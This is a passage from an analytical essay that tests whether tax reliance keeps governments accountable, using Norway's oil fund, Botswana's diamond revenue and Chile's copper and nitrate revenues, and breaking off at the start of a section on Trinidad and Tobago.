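The voters Listhaug studied thought the government spent too little. Twenty years later, the economist Martin Bech Holte made the opposite complaint in *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The Country That Became Too Rich"), a 2025 book that set off a long public debate. He argued that oil money had let politicians and voters avoid hard choices, so Norway spent a lot, got too little for it and let productivity stagnate.

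Oil fund money could plausibly weaken taxpayers' scrutiny of public spending. If the fund covers 26 kroner of every 100 that the state spends, a public service that costs 100 seems to cost taxpayers 74, so they have less reason to ask whether it is worth the full price. Recent budgets contain some decisions that a poorer government might have resisted. In the spring of 2025, the government raised its planned fund spending for that year from 460.1 to 542.4 billion kroner, according to Zawya's *Norway to raise 2025 wealth fund spending to 52bln* (2025). In March 2026, with energy prices high, the Storting cut fuel taxes at a cost of 5.5 billion, and the government expected to spend 21.5 billion helping households with electricity bills. Its budget for 2027 included an income tax cut of 6.4 billion, the largest in 20 years according to the governing Arbeiderpartiet's *Arbeiderparti-regjeringens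 forslag til statsbudsjett* (2026).

Much of this has explanations other than a loss of fiscal discipline. The 2025 increase went partly to Ukraine, and Blöchliger, in the OECD's 2026 survey of the Norwegian economy, links the growth of public spending to defence and aid to Ukraine. Structural spending in 2025 was 511 billion in the final accounts, well below the revised plan. The tax cut is worth about 0.4 per cent of mainland taxes. In May the government proposed abandoning a planned ship tunnel at Stad, which would save 8.6 billion over time. It also left the 164 billion windfall unspent, which a government with no discipline would be unlikely to do. Productivity growth has also been slow in much of Europe, including in countries without an oil fund.

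The more serious worry is that Norway can follow its own rule and still become more dependent on the fund. The rule ties fund spending over time to the fund's expected real return, now 3 per cent, and spending has stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 per cent. But the fund more than doubled in value between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026, so a similar percentage is now far more money. About 80 per cent of the growth since the start of 2024 came from investment returns, not new oil money. The ministry warns that the budget is now more vulnerable to a lasting fall in the fund's value. In 2025 the fund dropped from above 20,000 billion kroner in February to just under 18,000 billion in April before it recovered. If a fall of 2,000 billion lasted, spending 2.7 per cent of the fund would provide 54 billion kroner less a year, which the government would have to make up through taxes or cuts.

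The oil fund has not made Norway's government less accountable in the sense that matters for the thesis. If Holte is right, the fund has made public spending less careful, but the Storting still votes on that spending and voters can still replace those responsible.

### Taxes or institutions?

The main alternative to the taxed-economy thesis is Wiens's explanation that Norway escaped the resource curse because it had sound institutions before it had oil. Parliament, courts, parties, a free press and a competent civil service were all in place by 1971, and they handled oil revenue as they had handled earlier revenue. On this view, taxes were a feature of a well-run country but played no particular role in keeping it accountable, and the oil institutions of the 1970s turned out well because a well-run state designed them.

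The order of events somewhat favours the rival explanation. Norway adopted parliamentary government in 1884, before it introduced a modern income tax in the 1890s. Universal suffrage was already decades old in 1949, when the Norwegian series begins and taxes were 31.6 per cent of GDP, so Norwegians did not win the vote in exchange for taxes on that scale. It seems at least as likely that they accepted such taxes because they already controlled the government that spent them.

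The size of the fund also weakens the bargaining argument. If Norwegians refused to pay half of their mainland taxes in 2026, the state would lose about 783 billion kroner, more than a third of its spending outside petroleum. It could take the money from the fund, which held 21,258 billion kroner at the start of the year. With a real return of 3 per cent, the fund could cover this loss each year, as well as its ordinary contribution to the budget, for more than 20 years, even if no more petroleum income arrived. A Norwegian government therefore needs its taxpayers much less than one might infer from the 64 per cent. It still cannot ignore them, because it needs the Storting's consent to spend the fund, and voters choose the Storting.

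A defender of the thesis could reasonably reply that laws about a fund last only as long as people with some power want to keep them, and that in Norway those people had jobs, businesses and unions that did not depend on oil money. Long experience of taxing them had also taught officials to read company accounts, which was useful when the companies were foreign oil producers. And as long as politicians treat the limit on fund spending as binding, extra spending has to come from taxpayers or other programmes, so the old dispute over taxes continues. The dispute is less sharp when the government stays below the limit, as it does now by spending 2.7 per cent of the fund rather than the permitted 3 per cent. The difference is about 64 billion kroner a year, more than enough to cover the 7.4 billion in November's agreement.

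Norway alone cannot settle the question, because it already had both the taxes and the institutions when oil arrived and has kept both since. The share of the budget funded by taxes fell from nearly all to between half and three-quarters, depending on the measure, and voters continued to remove governments in elections. This is evidence against the claim that accountability weakens in step with tax reliance, but not against the claim that a state must get most of its money from taxes, because Norway always has. Comparing Norwegian municipalities helps a little, because some receive large hydropower revenues under the same national institutions. A better test would be a country that held real elections but had hardly any taxpayers when the resource money arrived.

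## Botswana: elections funded largely by diamonds

Botswana held its first general election in 1965 and became independent from Britain in 1966, when it was one of the poorest countries in the world and few of its people earned enough to tax. British grants paid for about half of government spending in the first years. Geologists working for De Beers, the diamond company, found the Orapa deposit in 1967, and the mine opened in 1972, according to Ndlovu and Vandome's *Mineral Resource Governance in Botswana* (2024). Elections therefore came before the state had diamond revenue or many taxpayers, so people can hardly have won the vote by bargaining over taxes. Historians often credit the chiefs' tradition of public consultation instead. It is harder to tell whether elections still constrained the government once diamonds paid for much of the state.

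### From British grants to diamonds

The government stopped needing British budget support in the early 1970s. A new customs agreement with South Africa had raised the government's income in 1969, and mineral revenue grew rapidly from the mid-1970s. At its peak, it made up 60 per cent of government revenue, according to the African Development Bank's *Botswana's Mineral Revenues, Expenditure and Savings Policy*. Between 1983 and 2014 the state collected an estimated 95 per cent of the mineral rent through royalties, taxes and dividends, mostly from Debswana, the mining company it owns jointly with De Beers.

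| Period (yearly average) | Mining's share of GDP | Share of state revenue from minerals |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–94 | 42.2% | 50.9% |
| 1995–2004 | 30.9% | 52.0% |
| 2005–14 | 22.0% | 39.9% |

A commentator quoted in the newspaper Mmegi said that minerals had funded 60 to 70 per cent of Botswana's budget twenty years earlier, but the average around that time was closer to half.

Minerals now supply a much smaller share of revenue, at 16 per cent in the 2026/27 budget that the finance minister, Ndaba Gaolathe, presented in February 2026. The figures in this table come from his *2026 Budget Speech* (2026).

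| Source of revenue, 2026/27 | Billion pula | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customs union receipts | 26.79 | 35% |
| Income tax outside mining, from companies and individuals | 19.76 | 26% |
| VAT | 15.10 | 20% |
| Minerals | 12.21 | 16% |
| Other revenue and grants | 3.36 | 4% |

### Customs money that citizens cannot withhold

Botswana's largest source of revenue is now the Southern African Customs Union, whose other members are South Africa, Namibia, Lesotho and Eswatini. The five countries pool their customs and excise duties, most of which South Africa collects, and divide them by a formula based mainly on how much each country imports from the others, how large its economy is and how poor its people are.

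The OECD's *Revenue Statistics in Africa 2024* (2024) treats Botswana's receipts from the customs pool as non-tax revenue. Shoppers in Botswana fund part of this revenue by paying duties through the prices of imported goods, but they would gain little bargaining power by refusing to pay. If Botswana receives a fifth of the pool and its shoppers evade 100 in duties, its government loses 20 and the other four governments lose 80, assuming the formula otherwise gives the same shares. To protect this income, the government has to negotiate with South Africa more than with its own citizens.

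The receipts also depend partly on diamonds, because Botswana pays for many of its imports with diamond earnings, and those imports help determine its share of the pool.

Whether Botswana now passes the test for the revenue version of the taxed-economy thesis depends on how one classifies the customs receipts. Income tax outside mining and VAT supply 45 per cent of budgeted revenue, and adding customs receipts raises the share to 80 per cent. Mmegi's *BURS tax target rises to P66bn* reports that the Botswana Unified Revenue Service (BURS) is to collect 86 per cent of the year's revenue. That target, 66.3 billion pula, must include customs receipts, because all other revenue comes to only about 50 billion. The 45 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to how far the state depends on its own taxpayers.

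Minerals supplied slightly more than half of revenue on average from 1985 to 2004, so Botswana failed the revenue test in that period however the other revenue is classified. It held general elections in 1989, 1994, 1999 and 2004, which would be strong evidence against the revenue version if voters could really have used them to remove the government.

### The people who pay income tax

Botswana more clearly fails the test of relying mainly on labour taxes. Income tax outside mining supplies 26 per cent of budgeted revenue, and companies pay some of that. The OECD has no figures for Botswana that separate personal from company income tax, and it counts no social contributions there. Labour taxes therefore probably supply less than a quarter of revenue. They also cannot have supplied most of it between 1985 and 2004, when minerals brought in half.

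The number of people who pay income tax is uncertain, but employment figures give a rough upper limit. About 150,000 people contribute to the pension fund for public officers, and the IMF puts them at 30 per cent of formal employment. That implies about 500,000 formal jobs in a population of about 2.6 million. Some of these workers earn less than the tax-free threshold, which the government raised from 36,000 to 48,000 pula a year in 2021, according to PwC. So probably fewer than one in five people pay income tax.

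Two smaller numbers are easy to mistake for a count of taxpayers. Benza (2013), in *BURS reforms widen tax base five fold*, reported that the tax register had grown from 50,000 to more than 250,000. It grew mostly because a new rule made individuals register. According to Mmegi's *BURS tackles low tax compliance*, individuals filed 38,000 returns in one year, out of 70,000 expected. Most employees need not file, because their employers deduct the tax and they have no other income.

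Public officers complicate the bargaining argument further. They make up nearly a third of formal employees, and probably a larger share of income-tax payers because the state pays comparatively well. The state funds the salaries it is taxing, and its payroll office can deduct the tax before paying them, so public officers could hardly withhold it, although they could strike.

The state has also been poor at collecting tax from everyone else. Mguni and Lewanika's *BURS exceeds targets* cites a revenue service analysis that found up to 60 per cent of those who should pay tax do not. Meyer-Cirkel's *Structural Reforms to Support Fiscal Consolidation* (2025) reports that a 2021 assessment found no systematic method for directing enforcement at the riskiest taxpayers and a chronic shortage of staff in the domestic tax divisions. Diamond money gave the government less reason to fix these problems,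 although many countries without diamonds have them too.

### How much of the economy lived on diamond money?

On the GDP figures, Botswana satisfies the income version of the claim. Mining produced 42 per cent of GDP in the decade when its share was highest, and 22 per cent in 2005–14. Because 42 per cent is an average, mining may have exceeded half of GDP in single years, but not for the decades that would count against this version. Mining rent was smaller still, since it is only part of the sector's output.

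But diamond money helped create the non-mining economy. Mineral revenue reached about 30 per cent of GDP in the late 1980s. If mining then produced 42 per cent of GDP, everything else produced 58 per cent. If the government had spent all its mineral revenue on wages and goods from inside Botswana, that spending would have equalled about half of non-mining output.

The real proportion was lower, because the government saved some of the money and spent some on imports. If half was saved or spent on imports, the direct contribution would have been about a quarter of non-mining output. Public employees' own spending increased the total effect. At the peak, between a quarter and a half of non-mining income probably came from the government's use of diamond revenue, but the evidence doesn't allow much precision.

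The ceiling is now much lower. Around 2014, mineral revenue was about 12 per cent of GDP, and spending all of it at home would have equalled about 15 per cent of non-mining output. The 12.21 billion pula in mineral revenue budgeted for 2026/27 is about 4 per cent of GDP, or roughly 5 per cent of non-mining output.

Botswana's budget principle made dependence on diamonds look smaller than it was. The government considered the budget sustainable if the ratio of non-investment spending to non-mineral revenue was below 1, as it was in most years after 1983. But officials counted the running costs of schools and clinics as investment in people, so a ratio below 1 did not show that non-mineral revenue covered day-to-day government. Diamond revenue could pay teachers' salaries for decades without breaking the principle, which also had no legal force. Even with school and clinic costs excluded, the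 ratio rose above 1 between 2001 and 2005.

Other evidence suggests that non-mining businesses gradually became able to grow without rising diamond output. The African Development Bank reports that the non-mining private sector grew by 128 per cent between 2004 and 2014 while mining shrank by 13 per cent. In 2024 mining output fell 24 per cent, yet non-mineral activity grew 2.8 per cent, according to the IMF (2025). But the government ran a deficit of 7.25 per cent of GDP in 2024/25, borrowing and using savings to keep up spending that diamonds had once funded, so businesses had not yet had to manage without that spending.

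Botswana therefore fits the income version better today than it did in the 1980s, when many people outside the mines depended indirectly on diamond revenue that the government controlled.

### One party for 58 years

Botswana has held general elections at least every five years since independence, and its army has never taken power. Courts have ruled against the government on matters it cared about. In 2006 the High Court held that the government had wrongly removed San people from the Central Kalahari Game Reserve. Daily News' *Fiscal position remains unchanged* (2026) reports that the 2026/27 budget includes pension arrears resulting from a Court of Appeal judgment on public employees' grades. Private newspapers criticise ministers openly, although police arrested the editor of the *Sunday Standard* for sedition in 2014 over a story about the president.

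The Botswana Democratic Party governed from independence until voters removed it in October 2024. The electoral system helped it. In 2014 it won 37 of the 57 elected seats with less than half the vote. Voters do not choose the president directly, and from 1998 the constitution let the vice president take over automatically when the president left office. Festus Mogae, Ian Khama and Mokgweetsi Masisi all became president this way, and each held office for more than a year before facing a general election.

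Diamond revenue was the least open part of the state's finances. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's 2013 Resource Governance Index ranked Botswana 8th of 58 countries for its wider political environment but 50th for reporting on its resources. Debswana's annual reports contained no financial figures. The government kept diamond contracts secret, and confidentiality rules prevented parliamentary committees from overseeing its negotiations with diamond companies. Parliament tended to examine spending more closely than revenue.

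The secrecy continued in more recent years. Ndlovu and Vandome describe the terms of a new De Beers agreement as a closely held secret when the government changed in 2024. According to Daily News, the 2026/27 budget sets aside 673.6 million pula to regularise a capital payment to De Beers that the government had first settled directly through the central bank in 2019. Members of parliament were therefore dealing with the payment seven years after it was made.

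The index raises the possibility that Debswana's payments to the state bypassed the treasury. The African Development Bank estimated that the state collected 95 per cent of the rent. This makes large-scale diversion before 2014 less likely, since the money appears in the revenue figures. The estimate relies on official data and assumes the mining companies earned a normal return, so it cannot rule out smaller losses. The stronger complaint is that citizens and their representatives could not check the accounts.

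These weaknesses can be used to defend part of the revenue version. If Botswana's government was less accountable than its reputation suggests, the country is a poor example of accountability without tax reliance. The ruling party lost power only after minerals' share of the budget had fallen well below the half they once funded. In 2024/25, customs receipts and VAT alone brought in about 42 billion pula, according to Mmegi's *BURS confident on P61bn tax target*, out of total revenue of 69.6 billion, so minerals can have supplied at most 40 per cent. Accountability was also weakest over diamond revenue, as one would expect if citizens ask fewer questions about money they did not pay in tax.

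This argument has some merit, but it doesn't make Botswana an ordinary rentier state. Opposition parties campaigned, newspapers published and judges ruled against ministers throughout the diamond boom. One party can also rule for a long time where people pay plenty of tax, as in Japan after 1955. And commercial secrecy may have come as much from De Beers's wish to control the diamond market as from the lack of taxpayers. Botswana is good evidence that competitive elections and working courts can survive for decades in a state that isn't funded mainly by non-resource taxes. It is much weaker evidence that such a state will be fully accountable, because nobody could know whether the ruling party would accept defeat until it lost in 2024 and Masisi conceded within two days.

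### The slump since 2023

Botswana's diamond exports fell from 5.8 billion dollars in 2022 to 3.5 billion in 2023, according to Ndlovu and Vandome. The economy shrank by 3 per cent in 2024. The government's original budget for 2025/26 included 15.75 billion pula in revenue from minerals, but by February 2026 it expected only 12.06 billion. It also cut its forecast for income tax outside mining by 2.69 billion pula, which suggests that the slump affected the rest of the tax base too.

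As diamond revenue fell, Botswana's government drew on past diamond revenue and borrowed, which postponed the need to ask citizens for more. This delayed the pressure to make concessions to taxpayers that the bargaining argument predicts. The government's main savings account with the central bank fell from a peak of 37.2 billion pula in 2014 to 2.91 billion in November 2025. Its net financial assets fell from about 40 per cent of GDP in 2008 to minus 30 per cent in 2024.

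The government also restricted spending. After the finance ministry took control of purchase orders in July 2025, monthly spending through them fell by almost half. In August, the government declared a public health emergency because the medical supply chain had collapsed. Gaolathe told parliament that people felt strongly about the condition of schools, hospitals and roads, and he agreed that it was unacceptable.

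Tax negotiations followed. In the 2025 budget Gaolathe proposed raising the company tax rate and the top rate of personal income tax by 1.5 percentage points each. He suspended the plan after people objected that the threshold for a "top earner" was unfair. The 2026 version raised the top personal rate by 2.5 points, but only on income above 400,000 pula a year, which spared people earning between 156,000 and 400,000 pula, who had also been in the top bracket. Company tax rose from 22 to 24.5 per cent on 1 July 2026 (Lute, *Botswana's Tax Overhaul*, 2026), less than the three-point rise in Gaolathe's February speech.

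This is a modest but recognisable case of revenue bargaining. The government needed money, taxpayers complained and it changed the terms. Taxpayers gained a more favourable tax schedule but no new control over how the government spends money or negotiates with De Beers. Gaolathe also promised a national meeting on tax with businesses, unions and citizens. In March 2026 the acting head of the revenue service acknowledged that many people remained sceptical about taxation and about his agency's ability to administer it fairly (The Tswana Times, 2026). By July the service was assuring the public that the reforms were not meant to increase the tax burden (Monnaatlala, *BURS moves to address concerns over new tax regime*, 2026).

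That assurance was hard to reconcile with the service's own forecast. The service expected the reforms to raise another 2.47 billion pula a year, mainly from businesses, high earners and foreign suppliers of digital services, according to Monnaatlala's *BURS projects an additional P2.47 Billion in annual revenue* (2026). This would cover only about two-thirds of the 2025/26 shortfall in mineral revenue, and most citizens would pay little of it directly, apart from any extra VAT.

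The new taxes also cannot explain the change of government. Voters removed the old government in October 2024, amid the slump and high unemployment, before Gaolathe proposed his first tax increase. They may have been angry about jobs, services or corruption. Falling diamond rents seem to have put the government under pressure first by limiting what it could provide, and only later by leading it to seek higher taxes.

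Political pressure has continued under the new government. In February 2026 the opposition politician Dumelang Saleshando called its plan to spend 103.6 billion pula with revenue of 77.2 billion "bad economics", as Makhaiza reports in *'This is bad economics'* (2026). By September Gaolathe had cut the deficit forecast from 26.4 billion pula to 9.26 billion. Reuters' *Botswana sharply reduces budget deficit forecast on revenue boost from central bank* (2026) attributes the improvement to spending restraint and higher-than-expected revenue from the central bank.

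The central bank had paid the government 7.3 billion pula, according to Tiro's *BoB pays P7.3 billion to Govt* (2026), about three times what the tax reforms are supposed to raise in a year. Botswana built up its foreign reserves largely from diamond exports, so some of this money is probably a return on past diamond wealth, though it is not mineral revenue. As with the earlier savings, the government could use it without needing to win taxpayers' support.

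Diamond revenue may also ease the pressure soon. In November 2026 the government raised its growth forecast for the year from 3.1 to 3.8 per cent after diamond production strengthened (Masendu, *Botswana raises growth forecast as diamond market recovers*, 2026). Later that month, Gaolathe still blamed the budget's difficulties largely on lost diamond revenue (allAfrica, *Botswana Govt's Belt-Tightening Continues*, 2026). If that revenue returns, the new taxes will be easier to repeal, and taxpayers may lose some of the modest influence they have gained.

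## Chile: a taxed economy with copper money reserved for the military

Copper, which Chileans often call "the wage of Chile", has paid for far less of the Chilean state than diamonds once did in Botswana. It supplied an average of 16 per cent of central government revenue from 2001 to 2014, according to *Evolución, administración e impacto fiscal de los ingresos del cobre en Chile*, a study by Rodríguez, Vega and colleagues (2015) for the government's budget office, Dipres. Copper's share of exports was much larger, averaging slightly more than half between 1960 and 2014, and in 2013 Chile mined almost a third of the world's supply.

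Their figure combines the income taxes of the ten largest private mining companies with everything that Codelco, the state copper company, pays the state. The table continues the series with Dipres' *Informe de Finanzas Públicas Primer Trimestre 2026* (2026) and, for the first half of 2026, Dipres' *Estado de Operaciones de Gobierno 2026* (2026).

| Year | Private mines, % of revenue | Codelco, % of revenue | Copper in total |
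|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2006 | 12.1 | 22.1 | 34.2 |
| 2007 | 14.0 | 17.9 | 31.9 |
| 2009 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 13.1 |
| 2014 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| 2025 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 2026, first half | 10.6 | 2.3 | 12.9 |

Copper's share of revenue rose sevenfold between 2003 and 2006, mainly because the price soared, but even at the peak almost two-thirds of revenue came from other sources. Another boom is now under way. In July 2026 the government expected the large private mines to pay more than 8 billion dollars that year, the most in their history, and Codelco to pay 58 per cent more than in 2025 (Vera, *Gobierno prevé que la gran minería privada pagará en 2026*, 2026). High copper prices also helped to raise central government revenue by almost 19 per cent in October (BioBioChile, *Ingresos del Gobierno Central suben casi 19% en octubre*, 2026).

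These shares are somewhat too low, because the ten companies produced only about 76 per cent of private copper in 2011–13. If the other mines paid tax at the same rate per tonne, copper's share in 2025 would have been nearly 12 per cent. Lithium payments to the state development agency would add less than half a percentage point.

The boom of the 2000s is a small test of the revenue version of the thesis, since the share of revenue from outside copper fell from 95 to 66 per cent in three years. The government did not become noticeably less accountable. Secondary-school students held mass protests in 2006 to demand better education from a state with a large surplus, and in 2010 the coalition that had governed for twenty years handed over power after losing the presidential election. The state also kept taxing the rest of the economy, and VAT stayed at 19 per cent even though Congress had earlier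 scheduled a cut for 2007. The test is limited, though, because the boom was short and Chile's fiscal rule and copper price panel led the government to save much of the money.

### Shoppers pay more than wage earners

Chile comfortably passes the test for the revenue version. In 2025, taxpayers other than the ten large mines supplied 75 per cent of central government revenue. Their taxes equalled 16 per cent of GDP, and ranged from 15.4 to 19.5 per cent between 2013 and 2023, according to USS's *Doble Click Presupuestario* (2025). Chile also passes the income test, since copper exports averaged about 16 per cent of GDP even in 2010–14, when they peaked.

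Chile fails the labour-tax test. VAT alone brought in 39 per cent of revenue in 2025. The OECD's *Revenue Statistics Latin America and Caribbean* shows that this mix is unusual for an OECD member.

| Share of all tax revenue, 2022 | Chile | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| VAT and similar taxes | 39% | 21% |
| Company income tax | 24% | 10% |
| Personal income tax | 11% | 24% |
| Social contributions | 4% | 26% |

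Labour taxes therefore supplied at most 15 per cent of Chile's tax revenue, compared with about half in the average OECD country. The monthly tax on wages, salaries and pensions produced only 8.7 per cent of taxes in the first ten months of 2025, according to Dipres' *Informe Ejecucion Mensual Periodo 2025* (2025). Most Chilean earners fall below the income tax threshold. Since 1981 employees have also paid most of their pension contributions into private accounts instead of to the state.

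Chile is thus an accountable resource exporter that funds its government mainly through sales and company taxes, which is evidence against the labour-tax version. It also counts slightly against the bargaining argument in general. Shoppers can refuse to pay VAT only by buying off the books, and few know how much they paid last year. If people scrutinise government because taxes on their own income irritate them, as in Collier's model, Chileans should be among the less watchful citizens of the OECD. Businesses are better placed to bargain, because they hand over the VAT and pay the company tax.

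### The Reserved Copper Law

For six decades, part of the copper money went to the armed forces under Law 13,196, the Reserved Copper Law. Congress passed it in 1958 under Carlos Ibáñez, an elected president and former general, a few months after a clash with Argentina over the islet of Snipe. The government published the law only in a restricted edition of the official gazette. The law first imposed a 15 per cent tax on the profits of the big copper companies to pay for weapons, according to the Chilean think tank Libertad y Desarrollo. Chile nationalised those companies in 1971, and after the 1973 coup the military government replaced the tax with a levy on the state copper company's exports.

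Under the final version of the law, which appears in Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 20.977* (2016), whenever Codelco exported copper or its by-products, the central bank deposited 10 per cent of the proceeds with the Treasury in dollars. Because the levy applied to sales, Codelco owed it even when it made little or no profit. If it exported copper worth 5 billion dollars that had cost 4.8 billion to produce, it owed 500 million despite a profit of only 200 million before the levy.

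If the levy raised less than a guaranteed minimum in any year, the state had to cover the difference from the ordinary budget. The minimum was 180 million dollars and rose with American wholesale prices from 1987. Taxpayers therefore guaranteed the military's income but could not find out how the military spent it.

The Treasury split the money equally among three secret accounts, one each for the army, navy and air force. The law kept it out of the nation's general accounts, and Mining Journal's *Codelco military funding change gets closer* describes the three accounts as outside parliamentary oversight.

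To spend the money, a branch of the armed forces needed authorisation from the Superior Council of National Defence, a body of ministers and military chiefs. The government then ordered the purchase by secret decree. The comptroller general, Chile's state auditor, normally checks that a decree is legal before it takes effect, but the law exempted these decrees. The comptroller could still audit the money, but only in secret. The council also had a small account of its own, which it could spend only if all three commanders agreed. Elected presidents and their ministers therefore had some control over the copper money after 1990, but Congress had no regular part in deciding how to spend it.

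Even parts of the state had trouble finding out what the law said. In 2010 Chile's transparency council, the Consejo para la Transparencia, had to ask the defence minister for the text before it could decide a request for access. In 2015 Rodríguez and colleagues, who worked for the office that prepares the national budget, noted that they could not know the original wording of a 1976 decree on the levy because it was secret. Congress ended the secrecy of the law itself in December 2016.

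Congress could still redirect the money by passing a new law. After the earthquake of February 2010, it moved 300 million dollars of the levy into reconstruction that year and another 300 million in 2011. It moved another 400 million in 2014, after a fire in Valparaíso and another earthquake.

### False invoices and repeal

In 2015 the Chilean magazine The Clinic revealed a fraud that the secret audits had not exposed to the public. Army personnel had used false invoices to draw copper money for goods and services that suppliers never delivered. The losses ran to millions of dollars, and a corporal involved had gambled large sums in a casino.

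Investigating judges charged soldiers and suppliers. From 2017 Judge Romy Rutherford led a wider inquiry into the army's finances and charged several former army commanders over travel money and discretionary funds. Those funds came largely from the ordinary budget, so some tax money was also open to abuse, at least where officers controlled it and few outsiders could check what they did.

Law 21,174 repealed the Reserved Copper Law in September 2019. It set up a multi-year fund for major defence equipment and a separate contingency fund (Libertad y Desarrollo, *Minuta Presupuesto 2024 Ministerio de Defensa*, 2023). The state makes a basic contribution to the multi-year fund, and the government plans purchases four years ahead. Codelco kept paying the 10 per cent, but the money went into general revenue. The rate is due to fall to zero in the early 2030s.

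The defence money now has its own line in the published budget. The multi-year fund was to receive 488 million dollars in 2025 (Dipres' *Ley de Presupuestos Año 2025*) and the same amount under the 2026 budget bill (Dipres' *Información complementaria de gastos establecidos por leyes permanentes*).

The armed forces can no longer count on this money, since the 2024 budget suspended the required transfers for a year. UNOFAR, an association of retired officers, complains in *Inconsistencias con las instituciones de la Defensa Nacional* that the 2019 law was supposed to protect defence funding from political pressure and the annual budget debate. The complaint is good evidence that elected politicians have gained control over the money.

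### The copper or the generals?

From 1990 to 2019, Chile used taxes to pay for most schools, hospitals and pensions, through a budget that Congress debated every year. It bought weapons with money from copper exports, through accounts that Congress could not see. Chile had the same voters and courts in both cases, so comparing them avoids many of the problems of comparing Chile with a country like Kuwait. At first sight, the comparison supports the idea that governments are less accountable for money they do not raise from taxpayers.

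Most copper money, however, also went through the ordinary budget. The only exception was the levy reserved by law for the armed forces, which brought in roughly a billion dollars in good years. Copper revenue of all kinds came to about 13 billion in 2006, so Congress could debate how to use roughly nine-tenths of it, just as it could with VAT revenue.

The military's bargaining power probably explains much of this. The generals rewrote the levy while they ran the country. In early 1990, weeks before they left office, they also passed a law guaranteeing the armed forces a budget no smaller in real terms than in 1989. That guarantee covered tax money, so the armed forces could evidently get favourable terms whatever the source of the revenue. Until the 2005 constitutional reform, presidents could not freely dismiss the commanders, and the Senate had appointed members, including former commanders.

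The armed forces' tax-funded budget was public while their copper money was secret, and bargaining power alone does not explain the difference. One reason may be that the copper money bought weapons, which governments prefer to keep secret, while taxes paid for salaries. Copper revenue was also easier to hide. It came from a single state company that earned dollars abroad, so the central bank could set aside a tenth before the money reached the budget. If the government had secretly diverted a tenth of VAT, someone would probably have noticed the gap in the tax service's accounts.

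The law also lasted fourteen years after the 2005 reform removed much of the military's political protection. Most Chileans never received a bill for the levy, which may have made repeal less urgent. Repeal followed the fraud scandal and years of complaints that Codelco needed the money for its ageing mines, without a taxpayer revolt. Military power seems to have created the arrangement, and the use of copper money made it easier to keep.

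### When nitrate replaced taxes

Chile's earlier nitrate boom is a harder test, because the country then relied much more on its mines. In the War of the Pacific (1879–84), Chile took the nitrate deserts to its north from Peru and Bolivia. Farmers abroad used nitrate as fertiliser, and Chile was almost the only source. The government charged a duty on every shipment, and these duties supplied roughly half of its ordinary revenue by the 1890s and in most years until the end of the First World War.

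Chile used some of its nitrate revenue to stop taxing its own citizens, as Collier's model predicts when resource rents arrive. It repealed a wartime tax on wealth and income, ended the state tobacco monopoly and handed the land tax to the municipalities. Nitrate companies, many of them British, paid the nitrate duty instead, and they could not move the deposits elsewhere.

Congress became stronger, although the bargaining argument implies that it should have become weaker. The constitution of 1833 already required the president to ask Congress regularly for permission to collect taxes and spend money. In 1890 Congress withheld permission to collect taxes in order to force President José Manuel Balmaceda to change his cabinet. When it failed to approve a budget for 1891, Balmaceda declared the old one still in force, and a civil war followed. The congressional side seized the nitrate ports,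 paid for its army with the duties and won. For the next three decades, Congress brought down cabinets every few months.

A legislature can therefore control a government that relies largely on rents if the government needs its consent to collect and spend them. Norway's Storting has similar control over the oil fund. In both countries, the legislature had its powers before the rents began.

Nitrate-era Chile was accountable to very few people, though. Only literate men could vote, and perhaps one person in twenty voted in a typical election. Landowners told their workers how to vote, and candidates bought votes openly. Many members of Congress came from the families that would have paid the taxes that nitrate replaced, so these families were represented while paying little tax. Chile had restricted the vote in similar ways before the nitrate money arrived, but a defender of the thesis could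 argue, and may be right, that the state had little reason to give ordinary people a say when it had so little need of their taxes.

The system broke down as nitrate revenue became unreliable. Prices swung sharply after the First World War, and German chemists had learned to make synthetic fertiliser. Congress introduced a general income tax in January 1924. In September, officers angry about late pay and political deadlock forced the president out. The army used its leverage when the state ran short of money, while the new taxpayers had little influence on events. Ibáñez ruled as a dictator from 1927 to 1931 and later signed the copper law as an elected president in 1958.

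### A dictatorship that collected taxes

Elected government returned in 1932 and lasted for four decades, as more and more Chileans gained the vote. By 1973 Chileans had long paid income and sales taxes, and most national income came from outside the mines. Copper exports averaged only 9.4 per cent of GDP in the 1970s. The armed forces nevertheless overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973 and closed Congress. Historians point to high inflation, disputes over land and nationalisation, hostility from the United States and conflict over inequality as causes. Conflict over inequality is central to the political scientist Thad Dunning's theory of rents and democracy.

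General Augusto Pinochet's government continued to tax Chileans until 1990, and in 1975 it introduced VAT at a rate of 20 per cent. VAT, which now raises more money for the Chilean state than any other tax, thus began under a dictatorship, with no parliament to approve it. It suits a government that does not want to bargain, because businesses do much of the enforcement. A shop can deduct the VAT it paid to its suppliers from the VAT it owes only if it has their invoices, so it has a reason to insist that they declare the sale.

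Chile is weak evidence for the taxed-economy thesis. It had a large taxed economy before the coup, during the dictatorship and after it, so the taxed economy cannot by itself explain why democracy collapsed or why it came back. The dictatorship does not refute the thesis, though, because the thesis is only that taxes help to keep a government accountable.

The taxed economy might have helped indirectly, by giving people livelihoods that did not depend on the government. But the best-known acts of resistance did not involve refusing to pay tax. The copper workers' confederation called the first national day of protest in May 1983, during a deep recession. In the October 1988 plebiscite, which Pinochet's constitution required, 56 per cent of voters voted against giving him another eight years in power.

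A clear case of revenue bargaining came only after elected government returned. In 1990 President Patricio Aylwin wanted to spend more on social programmes but did not control the Senate, partly because of its appointed members, so his government negotiated a tax increase with Renovación Nacional, a right-wing party. Company tax rose from 10 to 15 per cent and VAT from 16 to 18 per cent. In return, the government agreed that much of the increase would expire after about four years unless Congress renewed it.

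## Trinidad and Tobago: parliamentary government dependent on oil and gas

Trinidad and Tobago, a Caribbean state of about 1.4 million people, has drawn a much larger share of its budget from oil and gas than Chile has from copper in recent decades. It became independent from Britain in 1962 with an elected parliament and an oil industry that was already more than fifty years old. Voters have since removed governments led by both main parties, in one case when energy was funding about half of the budget. The country is therefore a harder test of the revenue version of the taxed-economy thesis than Norway or Chile. In one respect it is a harder test than Botswana, where the ruling party did not lose power until the diamond share of revenue had fallen well below half.

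### Where the money comes from

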